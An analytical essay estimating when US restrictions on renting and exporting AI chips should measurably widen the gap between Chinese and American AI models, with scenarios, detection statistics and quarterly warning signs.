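Chinese platforms may want their training runs to grow more slowly than this timetable assumes. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though spending is a loose guide to the size of training runs. If Chinese platforms wanted runs to grow only fourfold a year, their central date under the 2023 rule would move from January to November 2027. Chinese holdings may also have grown faster than 1.9-fold in 2024 and 2025, when smuggling rose sharply, which would also make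 the date later.

### Dates still to come

The two platform calculations cannot describe the same firm. A platform that had followed the central case since 2023 would have outgrown its chips in mid-2026 and have none to spare in February 2027, so the new rule would affect it almost as quickly as it would a small laboratory. The second calculation fits a platform that kept its training runs modest, as DeepSeek did.

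Tencent seems to fall between the two. According to Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages*, Tencent's president told investors in May 2025 that the company had "ample high-end chips" for several more training cycles. If he meant three cycles of eight months each, the chips would have lasted until about May 2027. In November 2026 he warned that the new rule would probably delay the next models, which suggests that Tencent had fewer chips to spare than the platform in the table.

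Platforms may also receive fewer of the chips they design themselves. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that the manufacturers TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu after the November rule. If the pause lasts, the platforms' chip holdings will grow more slowly than in the central case.

The platform's latest date, January 2030, is a poor test. UBS forecasts that Chinese chipmakers could by then supply most of the country's AI processors, so a shortage due in 2030 might never happen. Small laboratories are a better test because all their dates fall in 2027 and 2028.

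### A check against the earlier restrictions

Huawei slowed its phone production two months after its last permitted deliveries, ran out of its own processors after 23 months and launched a new 5G phone after 35. Counted from 17 February 2027, the same intervals end in April 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. April 2027 is a month before the small laboratory's early date, and January 2029 is a month after the platform's central date.

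The match with the small laboratory is more informative than the match with the platform, because a developer whose rental ends loses the chips completely, as Huawei did when it sold its chips.

The third interval makes the latest dates less reliable, because a substitute may arrive by then. Wilse-Samson notes in *High Technology Competition* that the factory that made the chips for Huawei's comeback phone reportedly produced many faulty ones, so the first product with a substitute chip is a poor sign that supply has recovered. In the Intel case, China replaced the refused processors in 14 to 22 months, which would mean an earlier substitute here, between April and December 2028. China had started on the Intel substitute well before the refusal, and Huawei's training chips have a similar head start.

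### Rhodium Group's scenarios

The dates depend on whether Washington enforces the rule. Rhodium Group modelled two policies in December 2026, each with weak and strong growth in Chinese chip production.

Under the transactional policy, President Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American computing power through US cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the government enforces the limits on renting and the ban on smuggling, and withdraws the H200 licences. In both scenarios, Rhodium treats closing the routes for smuggling and unregulated renting as necessary for a coherent policy, so neither matches how the rules were enforced over the past four years.

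The table converts Rhodium's ratios of American to Chinese compute into months of delay at 15-fold annual growth in effective compute.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese chips | 2030, strong growth in Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (9 months) | 5 times (7 months) | 3 times (5 months) |
| Strict | 12 times, up from 6 (11 months, up from 8) | 17 times (13 months) | 5 times (7 months) |

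In 2027, the delays under the two policies differ by a little over two months. Models trained on that year's chips would mostly appear in 2028, so even a perfectly enforced rule would leave only a small difference for outsiders to detect.

In the 2030 figures, Chinese chip production affects the gap as much as American policy does. Changing either while holding the other fixed alters the gap by a factor of 1.7 to 3.4. Within the strict scenario, Rhodium expects growth in Chinese chip production to become the dominant variable towards 2030. Strict enforcement with strong Chinese production gives the same fivefold gap as bargaining with weak production. Under the strict policy, the gap could also peak in 2027 and then close, which would confirm both the defenders' claim that the effect comes late and the critics' claim that it doesn't last. Neither side has said how long a gap has to stay wide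 to count as lasting.

Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two policies is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House will keep the government from committing to either. There are signs in both directions. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers, on the Entity List along with six other South-East Asian entities. But ChinaTalk is unsure whether the department will enforce the rule on renting.

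### How large the effect should be

The doubling of the compute gap that Rhodium describes for 2027 would add about three months to the capability gap. The November rule alone would add less. ChinaTalk's headline figure of six months is how much later Chinese firms reach a given amount of compute, and a model's capability depends only partly on compute. If Chinese compute grows 1.9-fold a year, a six-month delay leaves Chinese firms with about 28 per cent less than they would have had. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that shortfall adds about six weeks to the capability gap. Stopping all renting, which ChinaTalk's figures suggest would delay compute by ten months or more, would add about two and a half months.

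If American companies stopped distillation completely, the gap could grow by about six months, twice the effect of Rhodium's doubling. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the Institute for Progress's estimate that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months without distillation. The measured lead is about six and a half months, and the institute thinks distillation accounts for the difference.

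That estimate is uncertain because Rhodium's sixfold ratio also fits the measured gap, without any contribution from distillation. If the sixfold ratio is right, ending distillation should change little. If the 16-fold ratio is right, the gap should widen soon after the American safeguards start to work, whatever happens to chips.

### How many releases it would take

The expected three-month effect is too small to detect from one model's score. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2 points, about three points either side of its score. The American frontier gained roughly a point a month in 2025, so three points is about three months of progress.

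Real differences between releases add to this. The three Chinese models of late 2025 trailed by 3, 7 and 7.5 months, a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 2.5 months. The number of releases needed to detect a wider gap is roughly

n = 6.2 × (σ/Δ)²

where σ is that standard deviation and Δ is the expected widening, both in months. The factor of 6.2 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real widening and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

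| Expected widening | Releases needed | Time, at eight releases a year | Time, at four releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (distillation ends) | 2 | Under 2 months | 3 months |
| 3 months (Rhodium's doubling) | 5 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 months (the November rule, on ChinaTalk's figures) | 18 | About 2 years | More than 4 years |

The times run from the first affected release to the last. Four laboratories would produce eight releases a year if each published a flagship every six months, as Moonshot has done. If the shortage lengthens those intervals to a year, as Moonshot expects, measuring its effect will take twice as long.

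These numbers are optimistic. They are based on the assumptions that the long-run average gap of seven months is known exactly and that releases are independent, although laboratories copy one another and share suppliers. With a standard deviation of four months, which is plausible given Epoch AI's range of 4 to 14 months, it would take about 11 releases to detect a three-month widening.

For small laboratories, the central estimate for the first affected model is October 2027, so a three-month widening of the gap could become clear between April and October 2028. If that model comes out in May 2027, the widening could become clear by November 2027. Both estimates depend on combining the November rule with tighter action on smuggling and H200 licences, as in Rhodium's strict scenario. The rule alone would probably have too small an effect to detect before 2030.

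### Signs by quarter

Other signs should appear before the capability gap widens. The table gives the quarter when each should first appear if operators lose their rentals on 17 February 2027.

| Sign | Small laboratories | Large platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rental prices and rationed service | First quarter of 2027 | First quarter of 2027 |
| Postponed flagship models | First or second quarter of 2027 | First quarter of 2028, or 2027 if Tencent is right |
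| Fewer experiments | Second quarter of 2027, in accounts published later that year | First quarter of 2028 |
| Smaller or less ambitious models | Second to fourth quarter of 2027 | Second to fourth quarter of 2028 |
| A gap that stays wider over five releases | Fourth quarter of 2027 at the earliest, more likely the second to fourth quarter of 2028 | After 2028 |

The first sign is starting to appear. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that Dell and Supermicro have told South-East Asian customers they cannot ship servers already on order.

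Moonshot's releases make a good test because they have been regular. The Business Times lists Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so at that pace the next flagship, K4, would come out around January 2027. A person with knowledge of the company thinks it could slip to around mid-2027. A K4 released in January would be weak evidence of the rule's effect, because Moonshot would have trained it before the deadline. If K4 has not appeared by the end of 2027, Moonshot's own forecast will have been too optimistic.

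Z.ai is a less clear case. It had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026. A person familiar with the matter blamed part of the delay on American safeguards against distillation. On 23 November the company instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5. That resembles the fourth sign in the table, but Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters.

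Which releases are delayed may indicate the cause. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Lin that action against distillation would affect some laboratories sooner, because it hampers post-training for intermediate releases, while limits on remote access would mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagships. If updates to existing models are delayed in early 2027, action against distillation is the more likely cause. If only new base models are delayed, limited access to chips is more likely. Moonshot complicates this test because it has reportedly switched to distilling from Google's and Meta's models.

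### Results that would count against each side

Given a standard deviation of 2.5 months for individual gaps, an average gap of nine months over five flagship releases is a reasonable threshold for detecting an effect of the rule. If the rule had no effect and the true gap stayed at seven months, the average would reach nine by chance about one time in 25. If the true gap grew to ten months, the average would fall short of nine about one time in five.

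Several results would count against the lag argument:

- The first five flagships from the laboratories that used to rent, released after October 2027, average less than nine months behind, although operators did end those rentals and smuggling did not replace them.
- The platforms' models are still only about seven months behind after April 2028, and known leakage was no larger than the table assumes.
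- The laboratories that lost rented clusters fall no further behind than Alibaba or ByteDance.

Failure on the first of these would weaken the claim about the November rule, and failure on the second would weaken the claim about the October 2023 rule, so one claim could fail while the other still holds.

Critics would have to revise their position if those five flagships averaged nine months or more behind, the former renters fell further back than the platforms, and the gap stayed that wide through 2028. Those results would contradict Graylin and Rosenwasser's claim that denying chips creates no lasting gap. Critics could reasonably ask for evidence that the former renters had fallen further back, because losing access to American models for distillation could also cause a nine-month lag but would affect platforms and start-ups in the same way.

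The critics' prediction of Chinese self-sufficiency needs a separate test. Paul Triolo, who has criticised the rules, told Lin that 2027 will be "a critical year" for whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs close to the performance of leading Western developers. Chan expects the real benchmark to be models trained entirely on Chinese chips. A flagship model trained that way and within seven months of the American frontier by the end of 2028 would support the critics, even if the rule on renting had worked as planned. If no Chinese developer had managed this by then, the critics would need to move their forecast to a later date or explain the failure.

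### Results that would settle nothing

A steady gap would be little evidence for or against the lag argument if the November rule never reduced the supply of compute. ChinaTalk finds that about half the spread in its results comes from differences in the share of renting the rule stops. If the rule stops a fifth of renting, Chinese compute falls about two months behind by the end of 2028, which adds only about two weeks to the capability gap.

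Licences are the simplest way for renting to continue. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand under five- to seven-year contracts. If BIS licenses most of those contracts, Chinese firms could keep renting into the 2030s. They could also rent inside the United States, which remains legal, or go through middlemen in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan, as a consultant suggested to the Hindustan Times.

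Smuggling on the scale of 2025 would also make the effect of the export rules harder to see. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips amounted to 480,000 H100-equivalents that year, 40 per cent of the 1.2 million that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese firms rent for frontier work. At that rate, smuggled chips would replace all the rented ones in two and a half years. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong would make the effect harder to see sooner if Beijing let them in.

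The gap could also narrow because American developers slow down. Rhodium describes the argument, made by Anthropic and others, that the United States can limit the pace of its own frontier development only if China slows down too. If American companies did slow down, Chinese models would appear to catch up without having improved any faster, and a narrower gap in 2028 would not be evidence against the chip rules.

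Finally, analysts could change the measure. Epoch AI's average gap is seven months between Chinese and American models, but four months between open-weight and closed models since January 2026. This three-month difference is as large as the effect of doubling the compute gap. Epoch AI has also just changed how it calculates its index. Both sides would therefore have to agree on one index, one version of it and one way of counting months before the first affected models appear, which could be as early as May 2027.
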